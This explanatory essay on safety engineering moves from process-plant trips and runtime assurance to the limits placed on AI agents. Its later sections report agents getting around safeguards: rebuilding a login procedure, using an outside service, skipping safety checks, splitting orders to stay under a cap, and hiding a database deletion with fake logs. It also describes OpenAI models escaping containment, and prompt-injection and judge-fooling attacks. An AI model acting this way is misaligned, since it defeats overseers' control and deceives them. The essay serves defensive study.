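| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% |
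| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% |

A safety system can do exactly what its specification requires even when the specification is bad. At Martinez, for example, the low-flow trip would have activated if the flow had fallen at its meter. Faults in specification and design account for 59 percent of the incidents, and adding installation faults brings the share that began before operation to 65 percent.

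These figures deserve less weight than people often give them. With only 34 incidents, the true share attributable to specification could be between about 27 and 61 percent even if the sample were random, and nothing suggests that HSE chose the incidents at random. Investigators also had to assign each incident one primary cause, but an accident like Texas City could count as a missing trip, a failed switch or poor operation. The analysis dates from 1995. The second edition of HSE's *Out of control* (2003) left it unchanged, and HSE maintains that the findings still apply.

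### Leveson's case against chains of failure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that the usual way of explaining accidents encourages these gaps. Her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* illustrates this way of thinking with a tank that explodes. Water gets in and corrodes the metal, which weakens and gives way under pressure. An engineer who thinks this way looks for the part that failed and makes it stronger or adds a spare.

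But an accident can happen even when every part does what its designers intended. At Monaca the valves opened on command, the alarm sounded and the pilots stayed lit, and the danger came from the combination. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control, in which people, software and equipment must together keep the whole plant within safe limits. An accident means that they failed to do so. On this view, a second, identical valve motor at Monaca would not have helped.

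Her method of hazard analysis, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from control actions instead of broken parts. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the plant states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe in four ways. For the command that closes the vessel's feed valve, the answers might be:

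| How the command could be unsafe | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The pressure passes 19 bar with the feed still open |
| It comes when it does harm | The feed closes while a burner downstream needs the gas, and the flame goes out |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve starts to close at 19.5 bar |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The trip resets itself and reopens the feed before anyone has found the fault |

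Finally, the analysts look for reasons each could happen. The cause could be a broken transmitter or an operator who believes a valve is closed when it is open. At Monaca, opening the tower-side valve is unsafe if the furnace-side valve is open and the pilots are lit. That condition leads directly to the interlock Shell added after the explosion.

### What reliability engineers reply

Reliability engineers can fairly answer that they look for more than broken parts. In hazard studies they already consider deviations such as "reverse flow", and the IEC standards cover systematic failures as well as random ones. Leveson's criticism applies much better to calculating a probability of failure on demand than to their practice as a whole.

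They also point out that STPA does not produce a probability. A company still has to decide whether the vessel needs one shutdown valve or two and how often to test them, and it cannot decide either from a list of unsafe commands. A calculated probability leaves out design errors but is still useful, because parts do fail, as the worn breakers at Salem and the sticking gauge at Buncefield did.

STPA also cannot make up for a mistaken understanding of the plant. The Martinez hazard team considered what would happen if the second valve was in the wrong position, but it got the direction of flow wrong. A team using STPA would probably have listed "the operator leaves the second valve open", but it could have made the same mistake and dismissed the hazard. A hydraulic calculation could have corrected the mistake, but Marathon made one only after the fire.

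The two approaches are most useful in sequence. Analysing control actions can show which limits and interlocks a plant needs, including in rare states such as a furnace returning to service after cleaning. Reliability calculations can then show how reliable each one must be. Shell's analysts had already recorded the danger at Monaca, so neither approach was needed to discover it. The analysts' mistake was to accept 11 procedures as sufficient protection.

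## Learning controllers inside fixed limits

The interlock Shell added at Monaca keeps the tower-side valve shut no matter who or what sends the command to open it. Engineers use the same idea to run controllers they cannot fully check.

A learning controller works out its own rule for moving a valve, from data or by trial and error, instead of following a formula that an engineer wrote. It may hold pressure steadier or use less energy than an ordinary controller. But its rule may consist of millions of numbers, and nobody can test it in every situation the plant could reach.

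If the vessel's owner installed a learning controller, the trip would still act at 18.6 bar, but its reliability target assumes one demand every ten years. If the controller drove the pressure to the trip point once a year, the vessel would rupture ten times as often, about once in 11,000 years. To meet the company's target again, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.01.

It is usually better to catch the controller's mistakes before they trigger the trip. Runtime assurance does this with a simple, verified mechanism that blocks, corrects or replaces the controller's commands while it runs. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers do not have to verify the mechanism again when the controller changes, and that verifying it gets no harder as the controller grows more complex. They still want some confidence in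 the controller itself.

### Handing over in time

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed the Simplex architecture, the oldest of the three main designs, to let a plant try new software without risking production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995) describes a line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last change to the control code had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

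It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody fully trusts, a simple controller that engineers have checked, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. On the vessel, the monitor might do the following every second:

1. Read the pressure and how fast it is rising.
2. Predict the pressure one second from now if the complex controller's command goes through.
3. Work out whether the simple controller could still keep the pressure below 18.5 bar from there.
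4. If it could, pass the command on. If not, put the simple controller in charge.

Suppose the simple controller closes the feed valve, which takes 5 seconds, and the pressure keeps rising at the same rate until the valve has closed. At 0.2 bar per second the pressure would rise another 1 bar, so the simple controller must take over by 17.5 bar. The monitor predicts one second ahead, so it hands over at about 17.3 bar. At 0.05 bar per second it can hand over as late as 18.2 bar. The trip acts at 18.6 bar however fast the pressure is rising.

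Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same point with a car that is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the system in states from which it can recover, which are only some of the states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

Engineers can map those states in advance, or the monitor can simulate the simple controller's response at each check. Simulation is often the only practical choice for a complicated system, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

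They also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it returns as soon as the pressure falls, the two controllers may swap back and forth and wear out the valve. They can instead keep the simple controller active until a release condition is met, such as a person finding out what went wrong. HSE's objection to trips that reset themselves applies here too.

The US Air Force uses a system of this kind on its F-16 fighters, where the human pilot is the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

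Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". They put preventing collisions last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. This is the same problem as nuisance trips that lead operators to bypass an interlock. To measure what pilots would tolerate, the designers had them fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They used the results to make the system wait until a pilot who was paying attention would already have acted.

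### Removing unsafe actions

A Simplex monitor replaces the whole controller, while a shield removes only the unsafe choices and lets the learner choose among the rest. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed the shield for reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The learner opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

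Engineers write these requirements in a formal language and add a rough model of the tank. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the tank always behaves in the worst way the model permits. The program finds every state from which the controller can meet the requirements forever, and the shield allows only actions that lead to one of those states.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, which brings the tank to 99. The program derived the 93-litre limit from the rules and the model, so nobody had to work it out. Even this small problem produced a game with 602 states, and the number can grow quickly as engineers add variables.

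The shield can sit before the learner and offer it a list of safe actions, or after it and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. Replacement works with a controller that has already finished learning. But a controller that trains behind a shield that replaces its actions may never learn to avoid unsafe ones, since the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say the shield has to stay on after training. A perfect record would not justify removing it, because the record depends on the shield.

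### Slowing down near the limit

Both of these designs can intervene abruptly. A control barrier function lets the controller do less and less as it approaches the limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define a safety margin *h* that is positive inside the limit and zero on it. In the simplest version, the rule is:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

The margin may shrink no faster than a set multiple, α, of itself. With a limit of 18.5 bar, the vessel's margin is 18.5 minus the pressure, so the rule becomes:

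rate of pressure rise ≤ α × (18.5 − pressure)

Let α be 0.1 per second. At 17.5 bar the margin is 1 bar, so the pressure may rise by 0.1 bar per second. If the learning controller asks for 0.2, the filter halves it. Here is what happens to the same request at other pressures:

| Pressure | Margin | Fastest rise allowed, per second | A request for 0.2 bar per second becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 bar | 3.5 bar | 0.35 bar | 0.2 |
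| 16.5 bar | 2 bar | 0.2 bar | 0.2 |
| 17.5 bar | 1 bar | 0.1 bar | 0.1 |
| 18 bar | 0.5 bar | 0.05 bar | 0.05 |
| 18.4 bar | 0.1 bar | 0.01 bar | 0.01 |

If the controller's command stays at 0.2, the pressure takes about 7 seconds to rise from 16.5 to 17.5 bar and another 23 to reach 18.4. In theory it never reaches 18.5.

The filter changes each command as little as it can. With one valve and one limit, it caps the request. With several valves and limits, a computer solves a small optimisation problem in every control cycle to find the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested.

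α determines how early the filter starts changing requests. With α at 1 per second, it would not change a request for 0.2 until the pressure reached 18.3 bar. That gives the controller more freedom but leaves little margin for anything the calculation has missed.

Sometimes the filter has no permitted command to send, for example when the feed valve is already shut and the pressure is still rising too fast. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this case. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive tests that show in advance where safety limits will conflict with equipment limits in a class of simple systems.

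A filter can also keep a process inside its limit and still make it run badly. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (Mousavi, Mestres and Ames, 2026) shows that an active filter changes how the system responds and can even make it unstable. Enforcing the limit does not keep the vessel near 15 bar either. If a controller were rewarded more for running at high pressure, the filter would let it hold the vessel at 18.4 bar all day with the 17-bar alarm sounding.

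### What the guarantees assume

All three designs come with mathematical proofs about a model of the plant. Three small errors on the vessel show what can happen when the plant differs from that model.

Suppose something the model leaves out, such as heat from a nearby fire, raises the pressure by 0.02 bar per second. Once the pressure passes the limit, the barrier filter requires it to fall, but the heating cancels the first 0.02 bar per second of that fall. The pressure settles at 18.7 bar, 0.2 bar over the limit and past the trip setpoint. Ames and colleagues stress that the filter pulls a system back towards the safe region after a disturbance has pushed it out, but here the disturbance continues.

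Delay is a bigger problem. If every command took 5 seconds to change the flow, a controller that kept commanding 0.2 bar per second would overshoot to almost 18.6 bar with α at 0.1 and to 19.4 bar with α at 1, and the trip would have to activate.

A bad sensor is worse still, because the filter relies on its readings. If the controller's transmitter sticks at 14.8 bar, the filter calculates a margin of 3.7 bar and keeps permitting a rise of 0.37 bar per second until something breaks. A Simplex monitor or a shield that used the same transmitter would miss the rise too. A shield can also fail if its model is wrong. If the tank's valve actually let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres would put 102 litres into a 100-litre tank, even though the proof is correct for the model.

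Engineers can add error terms to the model and leave a buffer inside the limit, though this reduces performance to some extent. They can also have the mechanism check its own inputs. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground. The vessel's fail-safe trip can instead act when its signal fails.

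Pressure is easy to measure, but a limit on distance to the nearest person is only as good as the software that finds the person. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), by the head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, analyses a warehouse robot that has to slow down near people. An AI model locates people from the robot's sensor data. The hazards Negri lists include workers in yellow vests unlike those in the training data, and a change of lighting that gradually makes the model less accurate. No component fails in either case. Negri proposes a supervisor that detects unfamiliar inputs and slows the robot in response, but in March 2026 Amazon had yet to schedule a pilot.

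A runtime filter should therefore be treated as part of the control system. On the vessel, it would reduce the number of demands on the trip, but it could not replace the trip because it shares the controller's transmitter and feed valve.

### Industrial deployments

Most of what is public about learning controllers in industry comes from the companies that built or bought them.

Google's data centres are the best-known early case. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind said that recommendations from a learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. Operators decided whether to follow the recommendations. In 2018 the companies said the system now controlled cooling directly, with average savings of about 30 percent. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety constraints.

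The companies say the system discarded actions with low estimated confidence, and the local control system checked the rest against limits set by the operators. Operators could take over at any time, and the ordinary automation served as a fallback. Google also kept the system inside a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. Cooling is a relatively low-risk place to start, because a data centre usually warms up slowly and failures mostly harm equipment and service.

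Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, trained reinforcement learning software on a simulator and then, in early 2022, let it run a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant in Japan that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Experienced operators had been adjusting the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not control it adequately. The companies adopted the software permanently in 2023 and reported that it used about 40 percent less steam than manual control.

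The software did the operators' routine work, not that of a trip system. The trial is decent evidence that it could do that routine work, but weak evidence about rare mistakes. A controller that averaged 30 dangerous errors a year would still have about a 5 percent chance of making none in 35 days.

Honeywell has since gone further in its advertising. In June 2026 it introduced Experion Cognition, a control platform whose AI agents handle abnormal situations on the operator's behalf, and demonstrated it at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) quotes a Honeywell executive as saying that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production". The same announcement calls the project a proof of concept and refers to the "potential" for a significant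 gain in efficiency. Borouge has yet to assess whether to use it more widely.

Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant as a veteran would. That could help with staff shortages. But when the agents meet something they cannot handle, the person who takes over will have had less practice than today's operators, which Honeywell does not mention in its sales pitch.

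Others in the industry expect less from AI. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that a panel of suppliers said AI would not replace process control systems. They thought the Middle East had gone furthest in adopting it, and that North American companies were more cautious partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

### The agent as a fallible operator

Scientific laboratories have begun to let AI agents built on language models operate physical instruments. At the Advanced Photon Source, an Argonne National Laboratory facility that produces intense X-rays for experiments, agents align equipment, take scans and look for features in samples. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes what the staff have learned.

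Their basic rule is to treat the agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Written instructions can specify how far a motor may travel, but the agent may misread or misapply them, so they do not count as a safeguard. Limits on travel, speed, exposure and the rate of commands belong in the instrument's firmware or the control software or, where neither is possible, in the fixed code of the tool the agent calls. A request outside the limits should fail before it reaches the hardware. The existing machine protection and the human operator both take priority over the agent.

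Du and colleagues also recommend a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. It lets the agent read a named set of signals and write only to those its task needs. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's computer, neither the agent nor any code it writes can lift the restriction. A plant's controller should likewise be unable to change the trip setpoint.

In one of their tools, an agent can read a motor's position during a scan, but the control software refuses a command to move the motor because the command has to go through the one slot that the scan is already using. This interlock works without any judgement or restraint from the agent. But it covers only commands that pass through that slot, so it cannot detect a person moving the motor by hand or another program communicating directly with the hardware.

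The same tool moves hardware as soon as the agent calls it, with no human approval. Its designers left approval to the software that runs the agent, so that the rule would be in one place where the operator can see it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that if that software has no approval step, the agent will move equipment unreviewed. This division of labour is reasonable, but it resembles the one at Buncefield, where the manufacturer relied on an installer to fit a padlock whose purpose he did not know.

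These are recommendations from people who run such agents, not a measurement of how well the safeguards work. The paper's strength is that it puts the limits where a process engineer would. Its agents are also easier to limit than many others, because a sensor can measure a motor's position and somebody can specify its range.

### What standards and regulators allow

The process standard allows a company to use a learning controller for ordinary control, but the company's estimate of how often the controller will fail is harder to defend than it is for a conventional one. Even ten years without a dangerous failure would support a claim of no better than about one such failure every three years, at 95 percent confidence, and a software update could make that record irrelevant.

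Putting AI in the trip system itself is much harder to justify. Negri argues that classical safety standards assume engineers can fully specify behaviour at design time, list the possible faults and validate the system once. He thinks none of these assumptions holds for large fleets of AI-driven robots.

ISO and IEC took up the problem in their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can show that it is safe:

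| Class | What engineers can do |
|---|---|
| I | Apply the existing functional safety standards |
| II | Apply them in part, and make up the difference with other methods |
| III | Find no set of methods that is known to be enough |

The report also distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions, AI that only helps engineers develop a safety system, and AI that does other work in the same plant. A learned controller behind a conventional trip falls in the last group. The report gives guidance and sets no requirements. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow, and Negri's slides gave 2026 as the expected date.

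Nuclear regulators have been similarly cautious. In 2023 the NRC published a strategic plan that ranks uses of AI by autonomy, from software that assists human decisions to machines that decide without human involvement. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly advised developers to consider an AI system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and to keep applying established safety engineering. Neither document is a regulation, and the American criterion requiring protection systems to be separate from control systems still applies to plants licensed under it.

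The vessel's trip has little need for AI, since comparing a pressure with 18.6 does not require learning. The case for AI is stronger for hazards that no simple instrument can detect, such as a person in a robot's path or a leak visible only on camera. For these hazards, a company could let the AI trip the process but never prevent a trip. A bad model would then cause spurious trips, but it could not stop the conventional trip from working.

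## Preset limits on the actions of AI agents

Developers can set limits on an AI agent before it starts work. An agent that buys supplies or edits code has no physical quantity such as pressure to keep within a range, so most of these limits apply to what it tries to do. Some restrict which files, networks and passwords it can access. Others restrict individual actions by listing the tools it may call and the arguments it may give them. A few cap totals or rates, such as money spent, hours of running time or calls per minute.

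### From proposal to execution

To delete a file, a language model must write a request that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software, often called the harness, then carries out the request. A limit can act between these two steps.

Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, describes an open-source prototype for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder. The proposal then goes through these steps:

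1. AgentWall intercepts the request before anything runs.
2. It compares the type of action, the file path, the command text and any network address with a written policy.
3. The result is "allow", "deny" or "ask".
4. If the result is "ask", the developer sees the exact command and approves or rejects it.
5. If the policy or the developer permits the command, a separate component runs it.
6. AgentWall logs the proposal, the decision and the outcome.

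AgentWall's default policy lets an agent read files inside the project, stops it from reading stored passwords and keys, and makes it ask before installing software with administrator rights. Aravind tested 14 calls, and 13 got the expected decision, in 0.2 milliseconds on average. The exception was a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall should have asked the developer, but it erred on the safe side and refused outright, because the command began with the same characters as one that would wipe the whole disk. The test shows that the software works, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the software would prevent, because a script submitted all 14 calls with no agent or attacker involved.

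Matching the text of commands can also let harmful actions through. An agent that is allowed to write and run scripts could delete a folder with a few lines of code that contain no forbidden command. Microsoft found a similar gap in its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. When one tool blocked an action, the agent could still carry it out through another route that skipped the check.

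Two research systems have had larger tests. *AgentSpec* (2026), by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules that each contain a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. It reports that the rules prevented unsafe actions in more than 90 percent of its coding-agent cases and added only milliseconds of delay. *Progent* (2025), by Shi and colleagues, restricts each tool's arguments, for instance by letting an agent send money only to listed recipients. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can hijack an agent, hand-written policies cut the share of successful attacks from about 41 percent to about 2 percent. Results like these depend on somebody knowing in advance which tools and recipients a task needs, which is easier for a benchmark than for a general assistant.

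### Limits on reach

Microsoft describes four failures that changed how it limits its agent. No attacker was involved in any of them.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| Its access token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired, so it read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure and got a researcher to complete the login | The harness now runs outside the agent's sandbox, and real credentials never enter the sandbox |
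| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet | The sandbox blocks every network connection that nobody has approved |
| It came across a customer's credential, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder not to use it | A filter, still in internal trials, removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it |
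| It was supposed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks, lost access to the logs after three, and went ahead because a past case looked similar | Every change to a production system now needs human approval |

The GitHub failure happened because the agent, the harness and the credentials shared one machine. Code that the agent wrote could read, change or stop the program that was supposed to check it. Each agent now works in its own small virtual machine, where it can install software and run any program. The rules are kept outside that machine, where the agent can't change them, just as a plant's controller can't change the trip setpoint.

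The agent still needs credentials to log in to services. A list of approved network addresses does not protect them, because GitHub has to be on the list and a thief could send a stolen credential there. Microsoft therefore gives programs in the sandbox a stand-in that is useless by itself. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy swaps the stand-in for a real, short-lived credential. The stand-in can be used only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

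Several people with different permissions may share an agent. Microsoft sets up the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking. Otherwise, someone who is only allowed to view a server could get the agent to change it, or plant something in the agent's shared memory that would influence an administrator's session later.

Limits on what an agent can reach are attractive because enforcing them doesn't require understanding the agent's action. A blocked connection fails whether the agent made a mistake or followed an attacker's instructions. But these limits would not have prevented the virtual machine failure, because the agent was allowed to shut machines down and did so without finishing its checks.

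### Limits on single actions

Microsoft's current rule lets the agent read without asking, requires approval before it changes anything, and forbids it to delete. The drawback is that restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as restarting a database that customers depend on. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each proposal by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and calls this the least settled part of its design. Such a guard ought to send a proposed shutdown to a person if two of five safety checks are missing.

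An agent can also change an action after someone approves it, for example by replacing the account number on a $400 payment to a supplier. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, propose tying each permission to one exact action, including the amount and the recipient, so that any change requires a new decision. Each permission works only once. In each of 100 trials of their payment example, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at the same moment, and exactly one succeeded. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, acknowledge that their design cannot ensure that every payment goes through the check.

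The harness can also reject a model's claim that a task is finished. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs that hid the deletion. They argue that the harness should require evidence that the model cannot produce just by writing text, such as a fresh run of the tests or a comparison with a saved copy of the database. HSE similarly expects a protection system to show that the necessary actions followed a demand. Of the 12 agent systems that Ng and colleagues examined, only two documented such a check.

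### One $2,000 purchase, four orders

Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $500 per order, and an employee asks it for four monitors at $500 each. The agent proposes a single order for $2,000, and the gate (the check between proposal and execution) blocks it. The agent then places four orders of $500, which all go through because the limit applies to each order separately.

The agent need not be trying to evade the limit. One way of doing its task failed, so it used another that worked. But because the $500 limit applies to each order, it does not cap the company's total losses. At one order a minute, the agent could spend $30,000 an hour without breaking the rule.

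The company needs a cumulative limit as well. Before each order, the gate adds the price to what the agent has already spent, and refuses the order if the sum is over the cap. With a cap of $1,000 a day, the four orders go like this:

| Order | Already spent | Total including this order | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $500 | Allow |
| 2 | $500 | $1,000 | Allow |
| 3 | $1,000 | $1,500 | Refuse |
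| 4 | $1,000 | $1,500 | Refuse |

The company now has two monitors instead of four. That may be fine for monitors, but half of a machine is useless, so the gate would work better if it checked the cost of the whole purchase before allowing the first order.

How much the agent can buy also depends on how the gate counts. If the daily total resets at midnight, the agent can place two orders at 11:55 p.m. and two more at 12:05 a.m. A rolling 24-hour total prevents this, although the agent can still buy two monitors today and two tomorrow. If the gate keeps a separate total for each seller, the agent can buy from two sellers, and if each agent has its own total, two agents can buy two monitors each. When two orders arrive together, the gate may check both against the same "$500 spent" before either has changed the total, so it has to set aside the money for each order before letting it go.

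Some losses fit under any spending cap. A $50-a-month subscription counts as $50 on the day the agent signs up but costs $600 over a year. A $400 order for the wrong part, or from a fraudulent seller, is within both limits, which reduce the possible loss but don't prevent bad purchases.

The company can choose the cap by working backwards from the harm, as engineers do for a pressure trip. Suppose someone reviews the agent's orders every Monday, and the company could tolerate losing $3,000 before anyone noticed. A cap of $3,000 a week would keep the loss within that limit, whereas a cap of $1,000 a day would allow the agent to spend $7,000 between reviews.

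### What a gate can guarantee

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out mathematically which rules a gate can enforce without error. In Ray's model, the gate is given the actions that have already taken effect and the next one the agent proposes, and it decides before that action happens. A gate enforces a rule without error if it never lets a sequence of actions that breaks the rule take effect and never interferes with an agent that is following the rule.

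Ray proves that a gate can do this for a rule if, and only if, the rule is a safety property and the gate can track whether the agent has broken it. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point and nothing the agent does afterward can undo it. "Never pay one recipient more than $1,000 in a day" is a safety property, because the violation happens with the payment that takes the total over $1,000. So is "send nothing after the user withdraws access". For such a rule, the gate records what has happened and refuses exactly those actions that would break the rule.

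"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because the agent could always confirm later, so there is no moment at which it has definitely broken the rule. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation might never come, but if it refuses, it may be stopping an agent that would have confirmed. A developer could instead require the agent to confirm each payment before making another. This is a safety property, and it leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

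The guarantee holds only if the gate has correct information. For the daily cap, it needs the true amount and recipient, and a clock that the agent cannot change. Refusing an action must also have no effect of its own, and the agent must be able to act only through the gate. The theorem cannot prove that a real system meets these conditions. Microsoft's agent found a way around the harness, so even a perfect rule inside the harness would not have stopped it.

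Rules can also become too complicated to check. Before relying on a set of rules, a developer might want a program to confirm that they can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A program can do it for a simpler rule language in which totals only rise. That language is enough for spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions, so developers have a good reason to stay within it.

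### Rules that need judgement

A gate can check a $1,500 payment against a $1,000 limit without error because it only has to compare two numbers. Enforcing a rule such as "never email personal data to outsiders" also requires deciding whether a message contains personal data. Developers usually give that job to another AI model, which will sometimes miss a violation or block a harmless action.

Ray measured this trade-off by running a small agent on AgentDojo 949 times without a gate, and 949 times with each of two AI judges:

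| | No gate | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| Share of calls blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict judge prevented most of the attacks, but the agent completed almost 30 percent fewer tasks. The lenient judge reduced task completion only slightly, and its apparent benefit could be due to chance. The agent was weak and completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so these percentages should not be applied to the best models of late 2026.

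Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge, but five succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Developers therefore cannot predict a gate's effect by replaying logs from an agent that ran without one. They have to run the agent again with the gate in place.

Attackers can target the judge as well. Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For 8 of 11 judges, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

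Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss no more than 5 percent of violations, and the only setting that qualified for any of them was to block everything. The test set was too small to produce any other result. Each calibration used half of the set's 35 violations, but the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5 percent miss rate, even for a judge that never makes a mistake. A larger test set might have shown that some of the judges were usable.

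### Recovering instead of refusing

Refusing is a poor response when the agent is already heading toward failure. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, applies the idea behind runtime assurance to language-model agents. Its guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns in a simulator to predict whether the agent could still avoid failure after a proposed action, and what to do instead if it could not.

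In one test, a shopping cart held seven items worth $469.89. The budget was $50, and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An unguarded agent began by removing items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. None of these removals broke a rule, but the third made failure certain, because the lowest total the agent could reach with its two remaining removals was $50.99. It finished at $118.98, while ReGuard finished at $40.94.

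ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of eight starting carts, and the unguarded agent did so for five. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, also stayed within it for seven when Pandya and colleagues gave it only instructions. Eight carts are too few to rank the three. A fixed rule that blocked any checkout above $50 would have protected the budget all eight times, but some shoppers would have ended up with nothing. Using both would make sense, because the learned guardrail would help the agent finish its task and the fixed rule would protect the budget.

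A moving car has no checkout to refuse. In simulated driving among obstacles, the results were:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given instructions | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| A version that knew the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |

ReGuard is much better than GPT-4o here, but it still failed in nearly one drive in five, which is far too often for a last line of defence. It overestimated its ability to recover, and identified only 56 percent of the actions it could not have recovered from. It also needs a realistic simulator to learn in, which developers do not have for most office work, and it learns one fixed definition of failure.

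### Approval prompts and the people who answer them

An approval prompt is an administrative control, because it works only if a person reads and thinks about it. Microsoft says its agent can make hundreds of tool calls to handle a single fault. If a person spent 10 seconds on each of 300 calls, the approvals would take 50 minutes. Microsoft argues that someone who has to approve every meaningful step is still doing the work.

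Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that users have stopped reading them. But someone who sees dozens of harmless requests for each dangerous one has little reason to keep reading carefully.

The evidence that people switch approval prompts off is clearer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any prompts in about 20 percent of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Carelessness alone does not explain this, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching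 the work and stepping in when needed. This suits mistakes that unfold slowly and can be undone, but it does not protect against a single command that deletes a database.

Switching off all prompts resembles a group bypass in a plant, because it removes the check on dangerous actions along with the check on trivial ones. Process engineers would treat so many bypasses as a sign of bad design, and the obvious remedy is to prompt the user less often. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that putting Claude Code in a sandbox cut prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. The agent could act freely inside the sandbox and had to ask only before going outside it.

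### OpenAI's training limits after September 2026

OpenAI tightened the limits on its unreleased models after two of them got past its containment. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it offline. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, where they also left messages.

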